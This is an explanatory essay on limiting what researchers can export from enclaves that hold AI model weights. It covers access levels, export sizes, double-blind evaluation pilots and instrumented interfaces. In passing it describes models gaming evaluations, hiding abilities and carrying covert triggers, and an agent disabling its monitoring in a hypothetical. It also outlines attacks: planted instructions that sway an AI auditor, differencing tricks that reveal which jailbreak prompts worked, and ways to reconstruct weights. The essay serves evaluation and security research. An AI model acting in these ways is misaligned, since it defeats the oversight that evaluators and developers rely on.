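# Controlling what researchers can export from an enclave holding model weights

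## What researchers take out of an enclave, and what it can reveal

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, usually many billions of them, until a program that combines them with an input text produces useful text. The program is comparatively short, and the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with the file can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Some developers publish their weights anyway. Others, including the makers of the strongest current models, keep their weights private and sell only access to the model's outputs.

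*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a thief can use a stolen weight file immediately, running and adapting it without doing any research.

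This secrecy hinders outside scrutiny. Independent researchers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, covert aims and weak safeguards, and much of that work requires looking inside the model or retraining it. Giving them the model file is risky. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes one leak. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), only evaluators with deep ties to a developer, such as its own employees, now tend to obtain copies of frontier weights.

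In an enclave, the weights stay where they are and researchers bring their code to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic agreement that deeper access permits more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide this access. It also reports a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

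### Working inside an enclave

Enclaves protect the weights in different ways. In a hardware enclave, the processor encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company renting out the machine cannot read it, and signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it is running. The attestation is trustworthy as long as the chip maker and the cloud provider do not collude. A network enclave relies on isolation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, places the weights in a subnetwork confined to one building, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. A physical enclave can be as simple as a guarded room on the developer's premises. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this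 kind to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who work on site.

The working routine is much the same in each. Trask and colleagues set it out for a hardware enclave. The developer first supplies a mock model, a stand-in that accepts the same commands as the real one, and the researcher writes and debugs code against it at home. Both sides then check the attestation. The researcher submits the code, the developer reviews it, and the enclave runs it on the real weights only after both have approved. Finally the enclave releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose when submitting the code. (In the double-blind form that gives the paper its title, the researcher's test questions stay hidden from the developer too.)

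Encryption stops an outsider from reading the enclave's memory, but it does not stop approved software from copying data out. Only the rules on exports can protect the weights against egress, meaning data leaving the enclave. An enclave may add an airlock, a checkpoint that holds each proposed export for review.

The results that researchers might want to export from an enclave expose very different amounts of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. She runs thousands of sentences through it, some of them obvious tests, and records the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while producing its answer. She then trains a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations to distinguish tests from ordinary use. She might want to export a single accuracy figure, the model's answers, the probe, or the whole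 set of activations so that colleagues can repeat the analysis. Another project might produce gradients, which measure how a result would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, or an adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the model's behaviour. A third might train a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary that splits activations into a much larger set of directions that people can interpret.

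### Levels of access

Three terms borrowed from software testing describe how far an outsider may look into a model. Casper and colleagues define them as follows:

- **Black-box access** lets a user choose inputs and study the outputs, and nothing more.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inner workings, for example some activations or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
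- **White-box access** is full access: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further.

Sources differ on what grey-box access includes. In Casper and colleagues' summary of techniques, ordinary grey-box access does not include fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the researcher's own data as grey-box, and reserves the ability to rewrite the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, for white-box access. A contract that promises only "grey-box access" therefore leaves unclear whether the researcher may fine-tune the model. The paper also combines each kind of model access with a matching amount of documentation to form three levels, AL1 to AL3, which Hurel and colleagues adopt.

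Another of Casper and colleagues' terms, *de facto* white-box access, fits enclaves better than any of these. Researchers with this access can indirectly run any process on the model except copying its parameters.

Access levels describe what a researcher's code may use inside the enclave, but not what may leave it. A researcher can use the model's gradients, which are available only with white-box access, to search for a prompt of about fifty words that defeats the safeguards, and then export only that prompt. A black-box customer with a large account may take away millions of words. The researcher is therefore the greater risk when judged by depth of access, but not when judged by volume of exports.

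### Four kinds of loss

Losing the exact weights is the most serious loss because it permanently gives the recipient the developer's complete model. It need not reveal any other secret. When LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta lost control of them, but it had already published the model's design.

Exports can also reveal facts about a model's architecture, such as the number of layers, their width and the total number of weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), of the confidential-computing company Tinfoil, write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights, or of the code that serves the model, can be highly sensitive. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the model's log-probabilities may be able to work out its internal width. A competitor who learned only these facts would have a hint about the model's design but couldn't run it.

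In distillation, an outsider collects a model's answers and trains another model on them until it acquires similar abilities. The copy has its own weights, and possibly its own architecture, so the original can lose its commercial value even if its weights file stays secure. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a joint warning about the practice by American security agencies. The warning concerned six firms based in China, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

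Some of the remaining secrets concern safeguards. An evaluator who probes a safety classifier, the separate filter that screens requests and answers, learns which requests get past it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Other secrets concern how the developer trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards. It would have needed chips, data and engineers to do so, whereas a thief with a weight file needs much less of each.

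A single leak can sometimes expose more than one kind of information. A weight file shows the dimensions of every layer, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that it can also reveal some of the innovations that went into making it. But neither a distilled copy nor a list of a classifier's weak spots contains the weights. Hurel and colleagues call both theft of the file and distillation "model theft", which makes sense if the concern is who ends up with a working model. It is better to separate them when deciding what may leave an enclave, because a limit strict enough to stop the file may do little against distillation.

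### How large the exports are

This section compares exports using an example model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, or 140 gigabytes (GB) in total. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its vocabulary has 128,000 of them. It has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which means that each layer produces a list of 8,192 numbers for every token in the text. Before choosing the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit.

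| Export | How the size arises | Size | Copies that equal 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token of text | log₂ of 128,000 choices | at most 17 bits | 66 billion |
| All logits for one token | 128,000 × 2 bytes | 256 KB | 547,000 |
| One token's activations, all layers | 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 1.3 MB | 107,000 |
| One probe | 8,192 × 2 bytes | 16 KB | 8.5 million |
| Rank-16 adapter for one matrix | 2 × 8,192 × 16 × 2 bytes | 0.5 MB | 267,000 |
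| That matrix in full | 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 134 MB | 1,043 |
| Complete weights | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB | 1 |

The last column compares sizes only. It does not mean that 107,000 tokens' worth of activations would give away the model.

The adapter in the table uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix unchanged and trains two thin ones, whose product the model adds to the original. Here the thin matrices are 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, so together they hold 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in the original. A researcher can also add the products to the original matrices and save the result, known as merged weights, which is a complete model of 140 GB. A researcher who refers to "my fine-tuned version" may therefore mean either a small adapter or a slightly modified copy of all the developer's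 secret weights.

Where the researcher does the computing matters as much. Training the probe described above on 10,000 tokens from a single layer uses 164 MB of activations. She has to export all of them if she trains the probe outside the enclave, but only the 16 KB probe if she trains it inside.

Real models can be much bigger than the example. McCann-Sayles and Verma report enclave tests on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights. Making a model wider increases the size gap between its weights and the exports, because doubling the width quadruples the size of a square weight matrix but only doubles the length of a list of activations.

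### The counting rule

One limit applies to every row of the table: **an export of *N* bits cannot convey more than *N* bits about the weights.** The reason is simple. A message of *N* bits can take at most 2^*N* different forms, so receiving it can at best tell the recipient which of 2^*N* groups the true weights belong to. In the notation of information theory, with *W* for the weights and *E* for the export,

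I(*W*; *E*) ≤ H(*E*) ≤ *N*,

where I is the information that the export carries about the weights and H is the information in the export as a whole. Put as a wager, seeing the export can multiply a thief's chance of guessing the weights exactly by no more than 2^*N*.

The rule is attractive because it assumes nothing about a researcher's honesty or skill. A researcher who encoded weights in the model's choice of words could still get out at most 17 bits per token, whatever code she used and however fast her computer was. Ordinary text reveals far less than that about the weights. For the rule to hold, *N* has to cover all of a project's exports combined, plus anything else the recipient can observe and a sender can vary, such as a file's length or arrival time.

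How much a thief must extract also depends on what the thief already knows. If a developer built its closed model by lightly adapting a public one, the thief needs only the difference, which might be the size of an adapter. The 140 GB in the table is the size of the stored file, so it can overstate how much a well-informed thief has to extract.

Casper and colleagues argue that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction. Releasing a small subset of weights is unlikely to do much harm. But releasing only the product of each weight and the activation that feeds into it might reveal the weights, because anyone who knows the activations can divide them out. They conclude that developers need a way to object to particular requests, with someone to adjudicate.

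The counting rule doesn't account for the value of the information. The width of the example model, 8,192, fits into 14 bits, fewer than a single token can carry, yet a rival might pay well for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about research ideas. Some of the most important, including the attention mechanism that today's language models rely on, are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call, so they lack what the report calls a natural "size defense".

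Distillation gets around the counting rule in another way. A million answers of 500 tokens each come to about 1 GB at most, less than 1 per cent of the size of the example model's weights, so by the counting rule they cannot contain the model. But the copier starts with a model that already handles language and uses the answers to train it further, so most of the information in the finished copy comes from the copier's own data and computing. How good a copy a given number of answers can produce has to be tested by experiment, because it cannot be calculated from file sizes.

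### Four views on what should leave

The most restrictive view is that only results the developer and researcher agreed on before the run should leave the enclave, as in the procedure of Trask and colleagues. A more permissive view would also release selected internal measurements, taken through a fixed interface like the one proposed in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which exposes signals for analysis without the raw parameters. Another approach puts a hard cap on the volume of outgoing data and relies on the weights being far larger than anything a researcher needs. Thiergart and colleagues include such a cap in their draft standard, and Anthropic had begun to apply a preliminary version by 2025. The most open view is that researchers should be able to export whatever others need to check their work. This goes a step further than *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler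 and colleagues, 2026), which argues for deep and secure access by outsiders so that the public need not rely on companies "checking their own homework".

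## The case for releasing only agreed results

The most restrictive view is that the developer and the researcher should agree, before anything runs, on what may leave the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company sells enclaves for model audits, describe an auditor who receives only the results of a computation that both sides accepted.

The main argument for releasing only agreed results is that little remains to vet afterwards. Suppose the agreed result is the share of 1,000 test questions that a model answers correctly. That score can take only 1,001 values, so it carries less than 10 bits. By the counting rule, a thief would need more than 110 billion such scores to steal the 140 GB example model. Reviewers study the code instead of judging whether an unfamiliar file is harmful, a judgment they may not make reliably. Once a developer has approved a benchmark program, it can approve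 the identical program for its next model with little further reading.

Releasing only agreed results also suits evaluators, because it helps them keep their tests secret from the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer that knows a test can tune its model to pass. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that recognised the conditions of the official emissions test. Tests can also leak by accident. Xu and colleagues (2024, cited by Trask and colleagues) found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined. If a developer's staff had to read every export, they would see the model's answers and could often work out the questions. They can check a score on its own without learning the answers or the questions.

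### How a double-blind evaluation runs

The double-blind evaluation by Trask and colleagues follows the enclave routine described earlier, from the mock model to the release of the result, and runs on PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined. If the model uses a standard interface, the developer can name that interface instead of building a mock. Once the evaluator has debugged the test code, one party rents the enclave. The only privilege this gives the renter is the power to switch the enclave off. After both parties have checked the attestation, the developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code, all over encrypted connections. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. The enclave then runs the test, sends out aggregate scores and shuts down, destroying the temporary key that encrypted its memory.

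The trust depends mostly on the attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the enclave computes a hash of it, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from its internal secrets, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key is genuine. Nobody can learn what the software does from a hash alone, so the design calls for public source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Either party can then rebuild the software and compare hashes. Each party also supplies a fresh random number for the enclave to include in its attestation report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a separate enclave design for safety benchmarks, relies on the same kind of signed hashes, and its users can reject a version of the enclave software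 once somebody finds a flaw in it.

The software must also provide no other way to get data out. On an ordinary server, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the code. The enclave's operating system has no remote login, keyboard or screen, and its applications have little or no ability to send messages out.

### Hidden code

Approving code normally means reading it, but either side's code may contain trade secrets. For instance, the program that runs a model reveals the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on a secret program being made up of calls to smaller functions, which call still smaller ones, down to operations such as adding two arrays of numbers. The functions at that level are public and reveal no trade secrets.

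The owner can redact the sensitive parts of the code. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted parts call only functions on an allow-list, and the other party receives the unredacted code with proof of the check. The allow-list includes arithmetic from public libraries such as PyTorch, but excludes any function that opens a network connection or writes data where another program would send it out. The other party never learns what the hidden code computes, but knows that it cannot send data out by itself.

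The allow-list does not control what goes into the agreed result. Suppose an evaluator redacts the formula that turns a model's answers into a score. If the redacted code could also read the weights, it could use ordinary arithmetic to encode some of them in the digits of a number, which the enclave would release as the score. The developer has to prevent this in the unredacted code, by fixing which data the redacted code receives and how many digits it may return. A four-digit score carries at most 14 bits, whatever formula produced it.

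### The pilots

OpenMined first tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave combined an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with an AMD processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The researcher who started the run received the result and could see the model's whole architecture but not its weights.

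With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Bucknall and colleagues considered the trial an early step because it covered only benchmarking and disclosed the architecture.

The first runs with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the MLCommons consortium. No model had processed these prompts before, and they concerned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks,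 hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. For AVERI's test, the enclave was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one 80 GB H100 GPU.

Neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. But the enclave released the model's answers, not just an average, and AVERI decrypted them for its staff to grade. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each would amount to about 1 MB, which is tiny beside a weight file but some 850,000 times as much data as the 10-bit score described above. Google could not have inspected those answers on their way out, because the pilot was designed to keep Google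 from seeing them. The pilot is therefore good evidence that two organisations can agree on a computation in advance, but weaker evidence that evaluators can work with aggregates alone.

It also fell short of the design. Replacing all of Google's proprietary functions with public ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect some of the code or confine it to an allow-list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. These gaps endangered AVERI's prompts more than Google's weights, which stayed on Google's computers throughout.

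Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing. They put the slowdown from encryption at less than 5 per cent. They hope that standard procedures will eventually make checking an enclave as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and intends to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

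Larger models will also bring technical problems. The 140 GB example model would not fit in the memory of the single H100 that AVERI's test used, and the strongest models need many processors working together. In their account of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between those processors could reveal proprietary information about the model. An agreement about results does not cover such a leak.

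### What a score leaves out

Restricting exports to agreed results does not restrict what the code may use inside the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that evaluators can find many failures only by examining a model's internals, and approved code can do that. The researcher who suspected that a model can detect when it is being tested could train her probe in the enclave and export the probe's accuracy. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Brier score, which measures how well a model's probabilities match what turns out to be true. Computing it requires the model's probabilities for each answer, but the enclave can do the calculation and release only the score.

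Releasing only agreed results requires the researcher to know in advance what to ask. Suppose a model gets 62 per cent of a set of chemistry questions right. The other 38 per cent might be wrong answers, refusals, or correct answers in a format the grading program did not recognise. She could probably find out by reading thirty of them. If only agreed results may leave, she has to guess the possible explanations, write code to count each one, and get both sides' approval again. Her count will miss any explanation she did not think of. Bucknall and colleagues see a similar problem in audits of training data. An auditor who can only ask whether a dataset contains a particular item may find copyright violations, but probably cannot do an open-ended search for harmful content.

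Averages are even less useful for rare events. If an AI agent tries to disable its monitoring in one run out of 10,000, the average is 0.01 per cent. The important result is the record of that run, because the average doesn't show whether the agent acted deliberately or ran the wrong command by mistake. The two sides could agree in advance to release any run that an automatic filter flags, but they would then export text whose content neither had approved.

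*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, in which an AI auditor examines private material inside an enclave and gives only yes-or-no answers. Its designers believe this leaves attackers very little to exploit. In the chemistry test, such an auditor could read the failures and report in a one-bit answer whether most of them were refusals. However, whoever owns the material can plant instructions in it, such as a comment telling the auditor to answer "true". The signed transcript would contain the instruction, so someone with access to the transcript could discover the trick later.

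Keeping an audit's methods secret from the developer can also make the audit less effective. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read an outside group's finished audit of one of their models and realised they could have helped the group find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and more information about the model, and would keep their independence. That may be right, but it would require the developer to disclose more, which a developer who favours agreed results is trying to avoid.

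### What repeated averages reveal

Two averages can together reveal an item's exact score, even if one alone reveals little about any item. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 prompts asking for dangerous help and scores each response 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused. The developer allows only the average to leave the enclave, because a list of the prompts that worked would be a guide to defeating the safeguards. The average is 0.370, so the model complied 37 times. The evaluator then requests the average without prompt 58 and receives 0.364, which is 36 out of 99. Removing prompt 58 lowered the count by one, so that prompt must have worked.

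In general, if *A* is the average of *n* scores and *B* is the average after leaving one out, the missing score is

*x* = *nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*.

The evaluator could recover all 100 scores from 101 averages, one over all the prompts and one with each prompt left out. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because every average covers at least 99 prompts. Rounding to one decimal place would hide the score for prompt 58, since the averages with and without it both become 0.4, but it would also make this model and one that complied 44 times look equally safe.

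The trick is much less of a threat to the weights. A thief could use the same subtraction on a program that returned the average of a set of weights, but isolating one weight per request would take about 70 billion requests for the example model. At the 2024 trial's pace of 28 minutes per request, that would take nearly four million years. Slow human approval is therefore a safeguard, which a developer loses by granting standing permission for unlimited automated variations.

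PySyft's standard rules do not prevent differencing. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* explains that the rules can tie approved code to one named dataset and allow it to run only once. But a request for the average of a slightly different set of prompts counts as new, so a reviewer has to notice how it relates to the earlier one. Developers who want limits on the rate of release, or a privacy budget, must write their own rules for these. A privacy budget usually works by adding random noise to every result, which hides the small difference between two averages, and counting each release against a fixed total.

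Developers can exploit repeated scores as well. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, in which Singh and colleagues found that one leading company had tested 27 private variants of its model and published the one that scored best. Double-blind evaluation would hide the questions, but a company that received a score for every variant could still pick the one that happened to do best.

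Refusing all similar requests would stop differencing, but it would also block ordinary corrections. An honest evaluator who discovers that prompt 58 was a duplicate and asks for the average again without it makes exactly the same two requests as someone trying to learn whether prompt 58 worked.

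## The case for releasing selected internal measurements

A model may answer differently when it detects that it is being tested, which would make an agreed score misleading. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. It may be visible in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or it may not appear in the text. Apollo Research (2026), a London organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter both forms. It warns that without this access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about the risk of losing control of a model.

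*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes letting evaluators measure a model's internals through a fixed interface and take away selected measurements, but never the weights. The paper names three problems that black-box tests cannot reliably detect. A model may suppress an ability, for instance by failing a biology test on purpose. It may contain a covert mechanism, such as a hidden rule that changes its behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. Or it may still hold dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators currently have only black-box access.

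Some evidence suggests that internal measurements reveal information missing from a model's text. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, describes a tool that translates activations into readable sentences. During the audit before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed evaluation awareness that the model had not stated. The digest also covers an experiment in which models scored as safer on benchmarks after being trained on descriptions of how evaluations work.

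Small public models may be poor substitutes in this research. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces an open-source tool for measuring activations, cites Read and colleagues (2026). They found one very large model gaming its evaluations and another showing evaluation awareness, but did not find the same in smaller models. But both large models have public weights, so the result supports studying large models rather than closed ones in particular. Closed models still need their own tests because their developers train them differently.

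Better black-box tests might reduce the need for internal access. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that replaying real users' conversations and simulating a model's deployment measure misbehaviour more accurately. But outsiders would need those conversations, which are private too.

### From running algorithms to a standard interface

The idea is older than the ICML paper. Apollo Research had suggested that privacy technology might allow evaluators to run algorithms on a model's internals without being able to copy them, and Casper and colleagues' *de facto* white-box access is much the same. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, then brought the idea into European policy with a brief on the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. According to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, Pour Demain called black-box testing insufficient and recommended adding *de facto* white-box evaluation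 and "outside-the-box" evaluation, which examines the developer's documents and how it built the model.

In March 2025, Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who worked on the problem at Pour Demain, helped divide it into four parts. Input privacy means that neither side sees what the other brings into the enclave. Output privacy means that nobody can infer those inputs from the results. Verification lets each side check that the right code ran on the right model. Flow governance determines who decides what information may go where, and who can change the rules. A hardware enclave provides input privacy and much of the verification, but not output privacy.

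### The glass-box architecture

The ICML paper calls its design "*de facto* glass-box" evaluation. The design builds on confidential computing, meaning the encryption and attestation that a hardware enclave provides. Cloud companies now sell this as confidential virtual machines, which behave much like any other rented computer. Developers therefore no longer have to write special software for them, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* from MIRI, an American AI safety institute. The ICML paper adds the fixed interface, which it calls the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, and a governed egress pipeline that limits how much an evaluator could extract.

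A researcher might want to know whether a model represents that it is being tested. She could ask the interface for the activations in layer 40 of the example model on 10,000 tokens of text. The interface would run the model and copy the activations to memory inside the enclave, where her code would train a probe on them. She would then submit the probe for export. The pipeline could check its format, add its 16 KB to her project's information budget, and either release it or pass it to a human reviewer.

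The developer would vet the interface once instead of negotiating every computation, so the researcher could follow up on unexpected results. If her probe fired on a third of ordinary conversations, she could try another layer the same afternoon.

The paper includes a formal threat model, which states which attackers the system should withstand and what they can do. An evaluator might cheat by collecting measurements to reconstruct the weights, and a developer might cheat by supplying a better-behaved model than the one it sells. McCann-Sayles and Verma count protection against such a swap among the benefits of an enclave, since auditors can know that they are testing the correct weights. To know this, an auditor must compare the hash of the weights in the enclave with a trustworthy hash of the weights that customers use.

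The paper also proposes three deployment layouts, which distribute trust differently so that as many developers as possible will take part. A flaw in the enclave mostly endangers the evaluator's tests if the developer runs the machines, as Google did in the 2026 pilot, but it could expose the weights if an outside host runs them. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer using their own machines, and evaluators have a reason to object to that arrangement.

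### What the four operations can answer

Pour Demain describes a similar architecture in a whitepaper. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma's summary, the architecture offers evaluators four operations: activation capture, steering, expert-routing analysis and input gradients.

Activation capture can show whether a model holds information that is missing from its output. Suppose a model answers a set of virology questions incorrectly, but a probe can identify the correct answers from its activations. The model may be withholding those answers, but the probe result does not prove this, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

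Steering can test whether the model does use it. The researcher changes a layer's activations *a* to

*a*′ = *a* + *αv*,

where *v* is a direction associated with some idea and *α* sets how strongly to push. To find a direction for "this is a test", she can average the activations on obvious tests and subtract the average on ordinary conversations. She then makes *α* negative, which weakens the idea, and asks the model to do something harmful. If it refused before and complies now, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. Apollo Research reports that evaluators used white-box steering in this way, to assess the alignment of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Steering can also damage a model's general abilities, so a careful experiment repeats the test with random directions of the same strength.

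Expert-routing analysis applies to mixture-of-experts models, where many layers contain a large number of alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few for each token. A record of these choices shows which parts of the model handled a request. An evaluator could check whether a suspected trigger phrase sends otherwise identical requests to different experts, even when the answers look the same. A difference would show where to look for a covert mechanism, but it would not prove that one exists, since harmless changes of wording also alter the routing.

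Input gradients show which parts of a prompt affected a result. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers, *x*, and the gradient ∂*s*/∂*x* measures how sensitive a chosen score *s* is to each number. The score might be the logit for the first word of a refusal. If a model stops refusing when a long document mentions a certain date, large gradients on that date could reveal the trigger. The evaluator could also ask the model why it complied, but its explanation might be wrong. Gradients only describe small changes, so she would still need to delete the date and run the prompt again.

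The four operations produce very different amounts of data. The sizes below are for the example model, except in the routing row, which assumes a layer with 256 experts, 8 of which handle each token.

| Operation | Raw result | Size | Smaller result that may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | One layer's activations for one token | 16 KB | One probe score (2 bytes) |
| Steering | One token of the steered answer | at most 17 bits | Share of answers that changed |
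| Expert-routing analysis | The 8 experts chosen for one token in one layer | 49 bits | How often the model used each expert |
| Input gradients | The gradient for one input token | 16 KB | One importance score (2 bytes) |

There are about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ ways to pick 8 experts out of 256, so recording one layer's choice for one token takes just under 49 bits (log₂ of that number). Even across 80 such layers, the routing record for one token would take less than 500 bytes, compared with 1.3 MB for the activations.

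A developer could therefore set a separate limit for each operation. It might release routing records freely but keep activations and gradients inside the enclave and export only the scores computed from them. Replacing one layer's activations with a probe score makes the export 8,192 times smaller. The drawback is that a colleague outside the enclave cannot try a different probe and can only check calculations that use the scores.

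### Gaps in a fixed menu

An interface can hide the raw weights and still reveal information about them, because activations and gradients both depend on the weights. The operations may also reveal more in combination than separately. Steering lets a researcher influence a layer's input, and activation capture shows her its output. If the layer were a single matrix *W*, which turns an input *x* into an output *Wx*, she could set one entry of *x* to 1 and the rest to 0, and the output would be one column of *W*. If *W* had 8,192 columns, she could recover the whole matrix with 8,192 such requests.

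This attack would not work as it stands on real layers, which have several matrices and steps that are not simple multiplication. But the attacker's problem has become smaller, because she can study one layer at a time, each with fewer than 900 million weights in the example model, instead of all 70 billion at once. A cautious developer could forbid raw activation capture while steering is on and return only text or probe scores.

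A pipeline that checked only the format of an export could not distinguish a probe from a column of that matrix, because both are 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each. The interface could prevent this substitution by training the probe itself on examples the researcher had labelled. She would then be unable to put other numbers in the file, but she would have to accept the interface's training method.

Some research needs operations that are not on the menu. None of the four operations changes the weights, so an evaluator could not use them to test whether supposedly deleted knowledge returns after a little further training. New methods also appear quickly. *vLLM-Lens* describes its software as less flexible than rival tools but fairly easy to extend with new measurements, including by coding agents. In an enclave, an extension changes the attested software, so the developer has to examine it before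 anyone can use it. If researchers needed a new extension every week, they would be back to needing approval for each computation.

### The state of the evidence

In 2026 Pour Demain ran vllm-lens, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for capturing and steering activations, on GLM-5.1 in an enclave with eight H200 graphics processors, and demonstrated its access controls. This showed that existing research tools can run on a very large model in an enclave. It did not show that the exports are safe, because GLM-5.1 is public under an open licence, as SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* records, and so there were no secret weights to protect.

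The software also covers only part of the proposed menu. According to *vLLM-Lens*, it works only on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Without extensions, it can therefore capture and steer those activations but does not offer expert-routing analysis or input gradients.

Measuring the model adds more running time than encrypting it. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) puts the extra running time from confidential computing at 5 to 7 per cent for a model of 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the figure rises to between 33 and 38 per cent with vllm-lens attached to copy out activations. Normally the software records the sequence of instructions for producing a token and replays it with one command. A replay skips the code that copies out activations, so vllm-lens switches the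 recording off. The main processor then has to send the graphics processor hundreds of separate instructions per token, over a link that encryption slows down.

Those percentages compare runs with and without encryption, so they exclude the slowdown from switching off the recording. In one set of McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, the standard software took 0.445 seconds without encryption. Attaching vllm-lens raised this to 1.567 seconds, and adding encryption raised it to 2.168 seconds. They expect a redesign could recover some of the speed by leaving the recording on for layers that nobody is measuring.

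The ICML paper concludes that confidential computing is ready for production use, but that the instrumentation layer it proposes is a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested. The first conclusion needs some qualification. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still adds a significant layer of defence. This is more reassuring for a developer that keeps the enclave in its own guarded building than for one that would have to send its weights to someone else's.

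The part that matters most for exports is untested. A public model such as GLM-5.1 would be a good test case. A team of attackers could use the interface within its limits, try to reconstruct some of the weights from what the pipeline released, and compare their reconstruction with the published file. Success would show which limits were too loose before any secret model was at risk, though failure would not prove the limits safe, since a better team might succeed.

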